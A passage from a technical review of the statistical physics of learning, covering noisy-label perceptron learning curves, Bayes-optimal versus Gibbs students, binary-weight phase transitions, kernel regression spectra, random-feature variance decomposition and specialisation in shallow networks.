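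When the loss counts errors instead, an output on the wrong side moves to the boundary if the penalty $s^2/2\delta$ is below 1, and otherwise does not move. A small change in $s$ can then produce a large change in $u$. Such jumps indicate a non-convex energy, for which replica symmetry may fail. For convex losses, the equations proved by Loureiro and colleagues have a unique solution, and they allow noise in the rule that produces the labels.

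Squared loss on labels $\pm1$ has a solution in closed form, because it is the linear model in disguise. Let $c=\mathbb E[y\,h_0]$, which is $(1-2p)\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for flipped labels and $\nu\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for Gaussian noise. The remainder $y-c\,h_0$ is uncorrelated with every component of the input. The student therefore sees a linear teacher with weights $cw^\ast$ and label noise of variance $1-c^2$, which is 0.36 even for clean labels. Without a penalty and for $\alpha>1$,

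$$\tan(\pi E_g)=\sqrt{\frac{1/c^2-1}{\alpha-1}} .$$

At $\alpha=1$ the student does no better than guessing, which corresponds to the peak in the regression curve. In the notation of the linear model, the best ridge parameter is $\lambda=1/c^2-1$, which gives $\tan(\pi E_g)=\sqrt{\kappa/\alpha}$.

### The Bayes-optimal student

Suppose someone knows how the labels arise, including the noise level, and draws the student from the posterior distribution, in which each weight vector has a probability proportional to $\prod_\mu P(y^\mu\mid w\cdot x^\mu)$. For flipped labels every training error multiplies the probability by $p/(1-p)$. This is the Gibbs distribution of the error-counting energy at

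$$\beta_{\rm B}=\log\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 2.20 for $p=0.1$. For Gaussian noise the matching energy is $-\sum_\mu\log\Phi(y^\mu w\cdot x^\mu/\sigma)$, which penalises an error far from the boundary more heavily than one close to it.

At this setting the teacher acts as one more replica, as in the Bayesian case of the linear model, and two of the overlaps coincide. Take a teacher drawn uniformly from all vectors of length $\sqrt N$. Given the training set, everything known about the teacher is the posterior, so the teacher is distributed exactly like a student drawn from it, and independently of that student. The pair (teacher, student) therefore has the same distribution as a pair of students, and

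$$R=q .$$

By the same argument, a student drawn from the posterior has an average training error of $p$ for every $\alpha$, because the teacher also gets a fraction $p$ of the training labels wrong on average.

A single draw from the posterior is not yet the best classifier. The best prediction for a new input is the majority vote of all posterior students. Their outputs scatter symmetrically around $\sqrt q\,z$, so the vote agrees with one perceptron whose weights are the posterior mean. This vector has squared length $qN$ and overlap $R$ with the teacher, which gives the errors

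$$E_{\rm draw}=\frac1\pi\arccos q,\qquad E_{\rm vote}=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{R}{\sqrt q}=\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt q .$$

For $q$ close to 1, the Gibbs algorithm's error is larger than the Bayes optimal algorithm's by a factor of $\sqrt2$. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds this factor for noisy examples and also shows that a network with a hidden layer can approximate the Bayes optimal vote.

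With $R=q$, a single equation remains. For flipped labels it is

$$q=\frac{\alpha(1-2p)^2}{\pi}\;\mathbb E_z\,\frac{e^{-t^2}}{p+(1-2p)\Phi(t)},\qquad t=z\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}},$$

and for Gaussian noise

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\alpha}{\pi(1+\sigma^2-q)}\;\mathbb E_z\,\frac{e^{-t^2}}{\Phi(t)},\qquad t=z\sqrt{\frac{q}{1+\sigma^2-q}} .$$

The table below gives the number of examples per weight that the vote needs to reach a given error, computed by numerical integration. In both noisy columns, 10% of the training labels are wrong. The last column gives the error of ridge regression with the best $\lambda$, trained on flipped-label data with as many examples as the vote needed.

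| $E_{\rm vote}$ | $E_{\rm draw}$ | $\alpha$, clean | $\alpha$, flipped | $\alpha$, Gaussian | Ridge, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 3.02 | 1.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 4.11 | 8.29 | 6.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 8.68 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 0.091 |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 22.0 | 45.7 | 123 | 0.057 |

At large $\alpha$, flipping a tenth of the labels roughly doubles the data needed to reach a given error, because it raises the vote's error from $0.44/\alpha$ to $0.92/\alpha$. Gaussian noise does less harm at small $\alpha$, since its wrong labels lie near the boundary, where a poor student is uncertain anyway. At large $\alpha$, however, the error under Gaussian noise falls only as $0.22/\sqrt\alpha$. Locating the boundary precisely requires examples close to it, where Gaussian noise makes the labels nearly random, while random flips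 still leave 90% of them correct.

Ridge regression is almost optimal when data are scarce but falls behind as the amount of data grows, because its error decreases only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$ even with clean labels. Other convex losses can do better. With clean labels, for example, the hinge loss with a vanishing penalty selects the student with the widest margin, whose error decreases as $0.50/\alpha$. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) examines how closely convex losses can approach the Bayes-optimal error.

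The vote also requires the correct noise level. Copelli (1997) studies networks with tree-like hidden layers when the assumed noise level differs from the true one, and finds regions of perfect, imperfect and impossible learning, with transitions between them.

### Why the lowest training error is not the best

With clean labels, the students that minimise the training error make no training errors, and picking one of them at random is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Such a student has a generalisation error of $0.62/\alpha$ at large $\alpha$. With flipped labels, minimising the training error is no longer equivalent to sampling from the posterior. A student can only get its training error below $p$, the fraction of flipped labels, by agreeing with some of those labels, which reduces its accuracy on new inputs.

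The size of the effect follows from the free energy. At large $\alpha$ both $1-q$ and $q-R^2$ shrink as $1/\alpha^2$, and the stationarity conditions become two equations for constants. Every error then has the form $C/\alpha$. For $p=0.1$, solving them numerically gives these values of $C$:

| Temperature | One student | Vote of many | One student, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2.20$, correct for 10% flips | 1.30 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
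| $\beta=4.60$, correct for 1% flips | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| $\beta\to\infty$, minimum training error | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.13 |

The value 2.1 is an estimate, because it assumes replica symmetry, which fails for this student. It is still more than twice the constant for the optimal vote. A single student does somewhat better at $\beta=4.60$ than at $\beta_{\rm B}$, because cooling reduces its random scatter. The vote averages this scatter away, so any $\beta$ other than $\beta_{\rm B}$ can only make it worse. Urbanczik notes that the best finite temperature depends on both $\alpha$ and the noise level, which is a problem if the noise level is unknown. Minimising the training error does not require knowing the noise level, so Urbanczik regards it as a reasonable, if suboptimal, strategy.

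In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*, Györgyi and Tishby had already examined how thermal noise can improve generalisation from noisy examples. Seung and colleagues find that it can also help when the student cannot represent the rule, so the generalisation error need not rise with temperature.

### Where the annealed approximation fails

The last column of the table comes from the annealed average. A student at angle $\theta=\pi E_g$ to the teacher gets a training label wrong with probability $e=p+(1-2p)E_g$, so the average factor per example is $1-(1-e^{-\beta})e$. The volume of students at this angle is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^N$. The annealed prediction maximises

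$$\log\sin\theta+\alpha\log\big[1-(1-e^{-\beta})\,e\big],$$

which at large $\alpha$ gives

$$E_g\approx\frac{1-p(1-e^{-\beta})}{(1-2p)(1-e^{-\beta})\,\alpha} .$$

For clean labels and $\beta\to\infty$, the approximate formula gives $1/\alpha$, while the replica result is $0.62/\alpha$. The approximation therefore has the right power of $\alpha$ but a constant that is about 60% too large. With flipped labels, the formula decreases steadily as $\beta$ grows, which implies that lowering the temperature always reduces the error. The replica calculation shows that the error rises again.

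The cause is that the annealed average describes rare training sets in which hardly any label was flipped. This shows in the training error. At $\beta=2.20$ and large $\alpha$ the annealed average gives a training error of 1.2%, although the true figure is 10%. At $\beta\to\infty$ it gives zero, however large the training set. The good agreement of 1.28 with 1.30 in the first row is therefore no evidence that the approximation describes the student correctly.

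Seung and colleagues compare a second approximation, the high-temperature limit, in which $\alpha$ and the temperature go to infinity together while $\alpha\beta$ stays fixed. Each example then has so little weight that the fluctuations between training sets average out, and one can replace the training error by its mean. One then minimises $\alpha\beta\,e$ minus the logarithm of the volume, and flipped labels only multiply $\alpha\beta$ by $1-2p$. If this held at low temperatures, flipping 10% of the labels would require 25% more data, but the optimal vote needs about 107% more. Seung and colleagues warn that the annealed average is unreliable for rules the student cannot represent, and this warning also applies to the high-temperature limit.

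### Binary weights and the jump to perfect generalisation

So far $E_g$ has approached zero gradually. If all weights of teacher and student are $+1$ or $-1$, it can drop to zero at a finite $\alpha$. The data term of the free energy does not change, but the volume of the sphere gives way to a count of binary vectors:

$$-\frac{\hat q}2(1-q)-\hat RR+\mathbb E_z\log2\cosh\big(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat R\big),$$

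where $\hat q$ and $\hat R$ are the conjugate variables of the overlaps, with signs chosen to make them positive.

The high-temperature limit is simpler, because only $R$ remains. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* uses it to explain the jump. A student with overlap $R$ differs from the teacher in a fraction $(1-R)/2$ of its weights, and the number of such students is $e^{NS(R)}$ with

$$S(R)=-\frac{1-R}2\log\frac{1-R}2-\frac{1+R}2\log\frac{1+R}2 .$$

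The free energy per weight, times $\beta$, is $\frac{\alpha\beta}\pi\arccos R-S(R)$. It is zero at $R=1$, where the student equals the teacher. As $R$ falls from 1, $\arccos R\approx\sqrt{2(1-R)}$ rises much faster than $S(R)$. A student that differs from the teacher in 1% of its weights has $E_g=0.064$ and $S=0.056$, and the ratio $E_g/S$ grows as the difference shrinks. The teacher is therefore always a local minimum, with a barrier around it.

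The free energy has a second minimum at a smaller overlap, and this minimum is the lower of the two until $\alpha\beta\approx1.70$. At that point the typical student's error jumps from 0.30 to zero. The second minimum persists as a metastable state up to $\alpha\beta=2.08$, so training can remain stuck in it. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) reports such a jump for discrete weights in both theory and simulation, with a metastable state at intermediate amounts of data.

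At zero temperature and with clean labels, the jump occurs when the teacher becomes the only student without training errors. The annealed average gives an upper bound of $\alpha=1.448$ for this jump. The expected number of error-free students with overlap $R$ is about $e^{N[S(R)+\alpha\log(1-E_g)]}$, and above this bound the exponent is negative for every $R<1$. The replica calculation gives a jump at $\alpha=1.249$, which *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) confirms rigorously. Scardecchia's figure of 1.245, quoted earlier, is slightly low. The 2017 paper also finds that a message-passing algorithm recovers the teacher only from $\alpha=1.493$ onwards, although the data already determine the teacher above $\alpha=1.249$.

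The effect of label noise on the jump depends on the kind of noise. Flipping labels with probability $p$ multiplies $\arccos R$ by $1-2p$ but preserves its sharp rise, so in the high-temperature limit the jump moves to $\alpha\beta\approx1.70/(1-2p)$. Recovering the teacher exactly also takes more data at any temperature. The teacher's weights contain $N$ bits, and a label with a 10% chance of being flipped provides at most 0.53 bits about them, so at this noise level no method can identify the teacher below $\alpha=1.88$.

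With Gaussian noise, the mean training error becomes $\frac1\pi\arccos(\nu R)$. It no longer rises sharply as $R$ moves away from 1, but only linearly, while $S(R)$ starts with infinite slope. The minimum therefore moves to some $R<1$, and the student never equals the teacher at finite $\alpha$. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, derives the noise from a teacher with more inputs than the student. The inputs that the student does not see contribute exactly this Gaussian term. With weak noise, there is still a jump to a good but imperfect student. In a calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking, the jump disappears below $\nu=0.995$, which corresponds to $\sigma^2\approx0.01$ or 3.2% wrong labels. At this threshold, the jump occurs at $\alpha=1.83$.

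In the high-temperature limit, the jump survives more noise, up to $\nu=0.965$ or 8.4% wrong labels. For noise levels between the low- and high-temperature thresholds, heating can create a jump that is absent at low temperature, and Sporre shows an example at $\nu=0.99$. After the jump, or if there is none, the student improves steadily. Sporre finds that the error against noisy labels exceeds its best possible value by an amount that falls as $(\log\alpha/\alpha)^2$. Since this excess is proportional to $1-R$, the error against the noise-free teacher falls as $\log\alpha/\alpha$.

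### Tolerating training errors when the labels are clean

Even without label noise, training errors can make a good student easier to find. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, study the binary perceptron with clean labels. Their "noisy solutions" are students that get some training labels wrong. They find that, at every positive temperature, the typical student of the error-counting Gibbs distribution is isolated, far from all others of similar energy, and algorithms that change the weights gradually do not reach such students.

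Some rare regions also contain many good students that lie close together. To find them, Malatesta and colleagues compute the entropy of $k$ students that share a training set and have a fixed mutual overlap. Unlike replicas, these students are real, and $k$ stays a positive whole number. If the entropy is negative for an interval of overlaps, no such group exists at those overlaps. This gap is called the overlap gap property, and it rules out a broad class of algorithms whose output changes little when the data change little.

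For students without training errors the gap opens at $\alpha\approx1.154$. Together with the two thresholds above, this divides the learning curve into four parts:

| $\alpha$ | Students without training errors | What algorithms find |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.154 | a dense region and many isolated points | a student in the dense region |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | isolated points only | students with some training errors |
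| 1.249 to 1.492 | the teacher only | students with some training errors |
| above 1.492 | the teacher only | the teacher |

Allowing errors moves the gap to larger $\alpha$. For pairs of students at $\beta=5$, it opens at $\alpha\approx1.195$ and an overlap of 0.988. At $\alpha=1.3$, where only the teacher fits all labels, Malatesta and colleagues calculate that a student in a close group has a clearly lower error than a typical Gibbs student over the temperatures they examine. The close-group student's error is lowest at an intermediate overlap and increases gradually with temperature. A message-passing algorithm run at positive temperature, with an extra term that pushes each weight towards $\pm1$, finds such students throughout the two middle ranges of the table.

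The thresholds for the gap are less certain than those for the teacher because their calculation relies on replica symmetry for the groups. Under this assumption, the computed threshold rises with $k$ when $k$ is large, which is impossible because any group of $k$ students contains smaller groups with the same overlaps. Malatesta and colleagues therefore treat their values as upper bounds. Some of their error curves also extend into a range where the entropy is negative, and no actual students correspond to those parts.

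With clean labels and $\alpha>1.249$, the student without training errors is the teacher itself, so the only reason to accept errors is that this student is hard to find. With flipped labels, a student without errors would be worse even if it were easy to find.

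## Kernels, random features and hidden layers

Every student so far has been linear in its inputs, apart from the sign function applied to the output in classification. Kernels and random features let a student represent nonlinear functions while staying linear in its weights, so most of the calculation still applies. Training a hidden layer makes the student nonlinear in its weights, and each overlap becomes a matrix with one entry for every pair of hidden units.

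### Kernel regression

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts a new label as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. To bring this into the form of the linear model, expand the kernel in its eigenfunctions $\phi_\rho$, which satisfy

$$\int p(x')\,K(x,x')\,\phi_\rho(x')\,dx'=\eta_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs. The eigenfunctions have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, and the numbers $\eta_\rho$ are the kernel eigenvalues. The student is $f(x)=\sum_\rho w_\rho\sqrt{\eta_\rho}\,\phi_\rho(x)$, and the teacher has the same form with weights $w^\ast_\rho$. The energy is the same as before, with $\sqrt{\eta_\rho}\,\phi_\rho(x)$ in place of the input components. The linear model is the case in which all $N$ eigenvalues equal $1/N$.

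Canatar and colleagues carry out the replica calculation for any set of eigenvalues. The overlap between the errors of two replicas is now $Q_{ab}=\sum_\rho\eta_\rho(w^a_\rho-w^\ast_\rho)(w^b_\rho-w^\ast_\rho)$, and the data part keeps its determinant. The weight integral still splits into one factor per weight, but the factors differ: weight $\rho$ has the matrix $\beta I+N\eta_\rho\hat Q$, where every weight previously had $\beta I+\hat Q$. The stationarity conditions therefore contain sums over eigenvalues, and for $\beta\to\infty$ they give

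$$\kappa=\lambda+\sum_\rho\frac{\kappa\,\eta_\rho}{\kappa+P\eta_\rho},\qquad \gamma=\sum_\rho\frac{P\eta_\rho^2}{(\kappa+P\eta_\rho)^2},$$

$$E_g=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_\rho\frac{\eta_\rho\big(\kappa^2w_\rho^{\ast2}+\sigma^2P\eta_\rho\big)}{(\kappa+P\eta_\rho)^2}.$$

The equation for $\kappa$ is still the only one to solve. Averaged over training sets, the student's weight $w_\rho$ is $P\eta_\rho/(P\eta_\rho+\kappa)$ times the teacher's, so the student learns a function once $P\eta_\rho$ exceeds $\kappa$. It learns functions with large eigenvalues first, which Canatar and colleagues call spectral bias.

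In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) also derive these learning curves for noise-free labels without replicas. They add one example at a time and calculate how it changes the inverse matrix that determines the student's error. The change is a ratio of two random quantities, and they approximate its average by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. They then treat $P$ as continuous, which gives a differential equation whose solution contains the same $\kappa$.

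### Parts of the target that the kernel cannot express

Some eigenvalues may be zero. If the teacher uses the corresponding functions, its output contains a part $f_\perp(x)$ that no choice of student weights can reproduce. The residual of replica $a$ on a training example is then

$$\sum_\rho(w^\ast_\rho-w^a_\rho)\sqrt{\eta_\rho}\,\phi_\rho(x)+f_\perp(x)+\varepsilon .$$

Like $\varepsilon$, the term $f_\perp(x)$ has no replica index, so it adds its variance to every entry of the covariance matrix, as noted in the second section:

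$$C=Q+(\sigma^2+\sigma_\perp^2)\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_\perp^2=\mathbb E f_\perp(x)^2 .$$

The part of the teacher that the student never learns enters the rest of the calculation in the same way as the training noise. The formula for $E_g$ therefore holds with $\sigma^2+\sigma_\perp^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, plus a constant $\sigma_\perp^2$ for the unlearned part itself.

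This equivalence is exact when the residuals are jointly Gaussian, for example when a linear teacher uses Gaussian input components that the student does not receive. For a general nonlinear teacher, however, two identical inputs would have the same $f_\perp$ but different label noise.

More data can therefore increase the test error even when all labels are correct, if the kernel cannot express part of the teacher. Canatar and colleagues simulated a linear teacher with 960 Gaussian inputs and a kernel that covers only 800 of them, so the missing part has a fifth of the variance of the rest. They found a clear peak in the test error without any label noise.

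### Two groups of eigenvalues

A kernel with a few strong functions and many weak ones shows how the parts of the formula interact. Take 100 functions with eigenvalue 0.005 and 10,000 functions with eigenvalue 0.00005, and let every teacher weight have $w_\rho^{\ast2}=1$. Each group then carries half of the target's total variance of 1. Write $a=0.005P$ and $b=0.00005P$. For $\lambda\to0$ the equation for $\kappa$ is quadratic, with the solution

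$$\kappa=\tfrac12\Big[1-a-b+\sqrt{1+(a-b)^2}\Big]$$

up to $P=10{,}100$, where the number of examples equals the number of weights, and $\kappa=0$ beyond. The last column below is the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2$ when the labels are noisy.

| $P$ | $\kappa$ | Error in strong functions, clean labels | Error in weak functions, clean labels | Extra error per unit of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
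| 50 | 0.889 | 0.338 | 0.551 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.805 | 0.224 | 0.581 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.699 | 0.104 | 0.595 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.260 | 0.0001 | 0.260 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |

With 1,000 examples, the student has learned the strong half of the target almost perfectly but has hardly improved on the weak half. At first, its error in the weak functions even rises above 0.5, the value for an untrained student. This happens because the student must fit every label exactly when $\lambda\to0$, so it uses the weak functions to fit whatever the strong functions do not yet explain.

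While the student is learning the strong group, the weak group plays two roles. Its share of the target acts as noise, because the student cannot yet learn it. Its eigenvalues act as a ridge penalty, because the weak functions can absorb the misfit on individual examples without disturbing the strong weights. Canatar and colleagues show that the curve in such a stage is the one for the linear model, with effective parameters

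$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{\lambda+V_{\rm weak}}{V_{\rm strong}},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2+T_{\rm weak}}{T_{\rm strong}},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the eigenvalues in a group and $T$ is the target variance it carries. Here both parameters equal 1 for clean labels. With 100 examples for the 100 strong functions, the linear formula gives an error of 0.309 for the strong half, plus 0.5 for the untouched weak half. The sum of 0.809 is close to the exact 0.805.

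The effective ridge also explains the last column. The factor has no sharp peak around $P=100$ because $\tilde\lambda=1$ is a strong penalty. At $P=10{,}100$ the factor is infinite because no weaker functions remain to absorb the noise.

Many common kernels have such a spectrum. If a kernel depends only on the distance or the angle between inputs, and the inputs point in random directions in $D$ dimensions, the kernel has about $D^k$ eigenfunctions of polynomial degree $k$, with similar eigenvalues. The student therefore learns the linear part of the target from about $D$ examples, the quadratic part from about $D^2$, and so on. Each stage can add one peak to the learning curve. The best ridge parameter in a stage satisfies $\tilde\lambda=\tilde\sigma^2$.

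### Tests on images and wide networks

Gradient descent on a very wide network with standard random starting weights produces the same function as kernel regression with $\lambda\to0$ and a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Canatar and colleagues used this kernel to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the student learned to separate zeros from ones much faster. The formula reproduces both learning curves. In the formula, the difference arises because the first few eigenfunctions account for more of the zero-one target than of the eight-nine target.

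They also used a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. With label noise of variance 0.5, both learning curves had the predicted peak, which was caused entirely by the variance between training sets. They computed the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from the complete data set, including the test images and their labels. The agreement is strong evidence for the formula, but someone with only a training set would first have to estimate these inputs.

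One test of the link between kernels and networks used a network with 50,000 hidden units, trained on inputs with 25 components. Its error followed the kernel formula up to a certain number of training examples, then departed from it. Beyond that number, the network's finite width and random initial weights affect the error.

### Random features and three sources of variance

The random feature model describes this effect of finite width. Its fixed hidden weights represent the initial weights of a network whose hidden layer barely changes during training. The trained student depends on the random draws of the training inputs, the label noise and the hidden weights. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the error each one causes.

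Their calculation rests on a simple fact about squares. If $f$ depends on a random object $\Theta$, then $(\mathbb E_\Theta f)^2$ is the average of $f_\Theta f_{\Theta'}$ over two independent draws. Every term in the decomposition of the error is thus an average product of the outputs of two trained students on the same new input, and the terms differ only in which randomness the two students share. Write $C(\cdot)$ for this average product, with the shared objects in brackets. Then

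$$\begin{aligned}
\text{noise variance}&=C(\text{inputs, hidden weights, noise})-C(\text{inputs, hidden weights}),\\
\text{initialisation variance}&=C(\text{inputs, hidden weights})-C(\text{inputs}),\\
\text{sampling variance}&=C(\text{inputs})-C(\text{nothing}),\\
\text{squared bias}&=\mathbb E f_\ast^2-2\,\mathbb E[f_\ast f]+C(\text{nothing}),
\end{aligned}$$

where $f_\ast$ is the noise-free teacher. The four lines add up to $E_g$.

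The linear model, which has no hidden weights, provides a check. For $\lambda\to0$ and $\alpha=0.5$, two students with separate training sets have an average product of $\alpha^2=0.25$. The product rises to $\alpha=0.5$ if they share the inputs, and to 0.6 if they also share noise of variance 0.1. The differences between successive products give a sampling variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.1. The squared bias is $1-1+0.25=0.25$, so the three terms sum to 0.6, as in the earlier table.

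In the random feature model each student contains an inverse matrix, and replicas enter through the identity

$$(M^{-1})_{ij}=\lim_{n\to0}\int\prod_{a=1}^n d\eta^a\;\eta^1_i\eta^1_j\;e^{-\frac12\sum_a\eta^a\cdot M\eta^a}.$$

This calculation applies the $Z^{n-1}$ identity from the second section to a Gaussian integral. Once Gaussian equivalence has replaced the nonlinear part of each unit with noise, the averages over data and hidden weights are Gaussian too. Unusually, d'Ascoli and colleagues need the second derivatives of the exponent as well as its value at the saddle point, because the required products come from small fluctuations of the overlaps around that point.

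For a linear teacher and very small $\lambda$, they find that the noise variance and the initialisation variance both diverge when the number of hidden units equals the number of examples. The sampling variance and the bias only have a kink there, then stay constant as the student gets wider. Because the initialisation variance diverges, the error peaks even with clean labels, unlike in the linear model. The nonlinear part of the hidden units causes this peak, since the student has to use features that are partly noise to fit every label. Beyond the peak, the initialisation variance falls towards zero in inverse proportion to the width. Some of the noise variance remains, because an infinitely wide student still fits the label errors.

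The decomposition also gives the effect of training $M$ students on the same data with different hidden weights and averaging their outputs. Averaging divides the initialisation variance by $M$. As $M$ grows, the noise variance falls only to the part that two students with different hidden weights have in common, but this part is finite at the peak, so a large ensemble has no peak. Giving each student a separate portion of the data instead would remove the noise variance for large $M$, but each student would have only $P/M$ examples.

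Simulations with 200 input components agree with these predictions. d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained five-layer networks to sort photographs into two classes, using a scaling factor large enough to keep the weights near their initial values. The average of 20 networks had an almost constant error beyond the peak, as predicted. With a smaller factor, which lets the hidden layers learn more, the error of the average rose again beyond the peak, which the random feature model does not predict.

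### Overlaps between hidden units

Now let the hidden layer learn. Teacher and student each have $K$ hidden units, and every unit has its own weight vector for the $D$ input components, so that $N=KD$ and $\alpha=P/KD$. The output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^K g(w_k\cdot x)$$

for some activation function $g$. A network whose output weights are fixed and equal, like this one, is a committee machine. An example now enters the energy of a replica through $K$ numbers $w_k^a\cdot x$, and their covariances are the overlaps

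$$Q^{ab}_{kl}=\frac{w^a_k\cdot w^b_l}{D}.$$

Each pair of replicas has a $K\times K$ matrix. Under replica symmetry, the unknowns are three such matrices, $m$ between teacher and student, $q$ between two replicas, and one for the units within a single replica. If $K$ is small and fixed, the bracket for one example becomes a $K$-dimensional integral for each student, and the number of unknowns is $2K^2+K$, or 21 for three hidden units. All other steps stay the same.

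Exchanging two hidden units does not change the output. A student with little data may therefore be unable to tell the teacher's units apart, in which case all entries of $m$ are equal. Splitting $g$ into Hermite polynomials shows what such a student can learn. Let $c_\ell$ be the part of the variance of $g(z)$, for a standard Gaussian $z$, that comes from degree $\ell$. If every $w_k\cdot x$ has variance 1, the covariance of the teacher's and the student's outputs is

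$$\frac1K\sum_{k,l}\sum_{\ell\ge1}c_\ell\,m_{kl}^{\ell}.$$

With $m_{kl}=1/K$ for all pairs, degree $\ell$ contributes $c_\ell K^{1-\ell}$. The student reproduces the linear part completely, but only a fraction $1/K$ of the quadratic part and even less of the higher-degree parts. If instead each student unit matches one teacher unit, which is called specialisation, $m$ is the identity matrix and every degree contributes fully.

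For large $K$, an unspecialised student thus captures only the linear part. For the rectified linear unit, it misses 27% of the variance, most of it quadratic, which is the same part that Gaussian equivalence replaces by noise. For the error function $g(z)=\operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, it misses only 4.5%. The number of examples needed is proportional to $D$ for learning the linear part and to $KD$ for specialisation.

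### Large width, but far more inputs than hidden units

If $K$ is large, a calculation with $K\times K$ matrices seems hopeless. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* simplifies it for $1\ll K\ll D$ by assuming that each matrix has one value on the diagonal and another off it, for example

$$m=m_d\,I+\frac{m_a}{K}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}.$$

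Six numbers then specify the three matrices. The sum over many hidden units is also approximately Gaussian, so the $K$-dimensional integrals reduce to integrals over the outputs, and the calculation works for any activation function.

The equations have up to three kinds of solution. In the permutation-symmetric solution, $m_d=q_d=0$, and no hidden unit in a student matches a particular unit in the teacher or in another student. In the specialised solution, both are positive. In the third, $q_d>0$ but $m_d=0$, so two students trained on the same data develop hidden units that match each other's but not the teacher's. The paper calls this memorisation, because the student has found weights that fit the examples without finding the rule.

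For a quadratic activation, clean labels and a posterior computed assuming noise of variance 0.1 ($\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.1$), only the permutation-symmetric solution exists up to $\alpha\approx0.7$. Beyond this point the other two solutions appear, and the specialised one has the lowest free energy. At this temperature, specialisation sets in gradually for rectified linear units and abruptly for the error function. At sufficiently low temperature it is abrupt for both activations, and the typical student before the transition memorises the training data. An earlier annealed calculation had found only the gradual transition for rectified linear units.

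With weak label noise and the matching posterior, the transition occurs at $\alpha=1$, where there are as many examples as weights. A weaker weight penalty does not move the transition but raises the error before it. A stronger penalty moves the transition to larger $\alpha$, and an extremely strong one prevents specialisation.

The paper tests these predictions using Langevin dynamics with $K=10$ and $D=500$. Runs that started near the teacher followed the specialised solution wherever it existed, while runs that started from random weights stayed unspecialised even beyond the predicted transition. In each range of $\alpha$, at least one kind of run agreed well with a solution of the equations, even though ten hidden units is not a large number.

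Students trained by plain gradient descent from random weights had the error of the memorising solution until $\alpha\approx2.3$ for rectified linear units and 2.5 for the error function, where they specialised. The theory, which describes typical students at a given training energy, predicts the transition at a smaller $\alpha$. It is unclear why training needs more data than predicted, and the paper suggests that replica symmetry breaking or rare groups of students may be responsible.

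### Width proportional to the number of inputs

When $K$ grows in proportion to $D$, this approach fails. A $K\times K$ overlap matrix then has about as many entries as the network has weights. The saddle-point method needs an exponent that grows much faster than the number of integration variables, and here both grow as $D^2$.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, start from the outputs instead. They assume that the outputs of teacher and replicas on a new input are jointly Gaussian, so that only their covariance matters. With output weights $v_i$ it is a series of single numbers,

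$$\sum_{\ell\ge1}c_\ell\,Q_\ell^{ab},\qquad Q_\ell^{ab}=\frac1K\sum_{i,j}v_i^av_j^b\left(\frac{w_i^a\cdot w_j^b}{D}\right)^{\ell}.$$

This does not yet solve the problem, because there are infinitely many overlaps. Those with $\ell\ge2$ also contain products of more than two weights, so their conjugate variables no longer give a separate Gaussian integral for each coordinate.

The series contains only two unknown overlaps, $Q_2$ and the average overlap $Q_W$ of matching units. The linear overlap $Q_1$ takes its maximum value, since a number of examples proportional to $D^2$ is more than enough to learn the $D$ coefficients of the linear part. Two unrelated units have an overlap of order $1/\sqrt D$, so all $K^2$ pairs together contribute about $K D^{-\ell/2}$. This vanishes for $\ell\ge3$, so only pairs of matching units count and $Q_\ell$ is a power of $Q_W$. For $\ell=2$ the same estimate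 gives $K/D$, which does not vanish, so $Q_2$ remains a separate unknown.

The overlap $Q_2$ compares two $D\times D$ matrices, each a weighted sum of products $w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}$ over the hidden units. Counting the weights that lead to a given $Q_2$ requires an integral over matrices, which Barbier and colleagues approximate in two ways. The first sets $Q_W=0$ and treats the weights as Gaussian, which turns the task into recovering a random matrix from noisy measurements, a problem with a known solution. The second allows $Q_W>0$ and adapts a replica calculation for dictionary learning, a different matrix problem. They compute the free energy both ways and use the lower value.

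Their student is Bayes-optimal. With little data it is in a universal phase, where the error depends only on the mean and variance of the hidden weights and falls slowly as data is added. In this phase the student learns the quadratic part of the target without identifying individual units, and all higher-degree parts act as label noise, just as the part of a target that a kernel cannot express does. At a critical amount of data the student specialises, and the error drops abruptly. For rectified linear units with Gaussian weights, $K=D/2$ and label noise of variance 0.1, this happens at $P\approx5.54\,D^2$, or about 11 examples per weight.

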